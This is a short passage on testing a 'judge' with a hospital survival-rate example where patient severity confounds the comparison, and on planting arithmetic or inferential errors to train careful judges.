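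A test of ability could ask the judge what would happen to Hospital A's survival rate if it treated twice as many severely ill patients, still 1,000 patients in all, with the same quality of care. The rate would fall from 90 to 85 percent. A judge who has seen only the overall figures can't calculate the 85 percent, but can work out that the rate would fall. If the judge says it would stay at 90 percent, they have treated the survival rate as a measure of care alone. A judge who answers correctly has a good reason to ask how ill each hospital's patients were, and to withhold a verdict until they know.

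Whoever wrote that question probably suspected the flaw already. A researcher who didn't suspect it might plant an arithmetic error, such as changing the standard error from 1.5 to 0.15. A careful judge would correct the error and perhaps trust the rest of the argument more, without noticing that the patients differed. To prepare judges for arguments like this one, some of the planted errors would have to be faulty inferences, such as a claim that the small standard error rules out differences between the patients.
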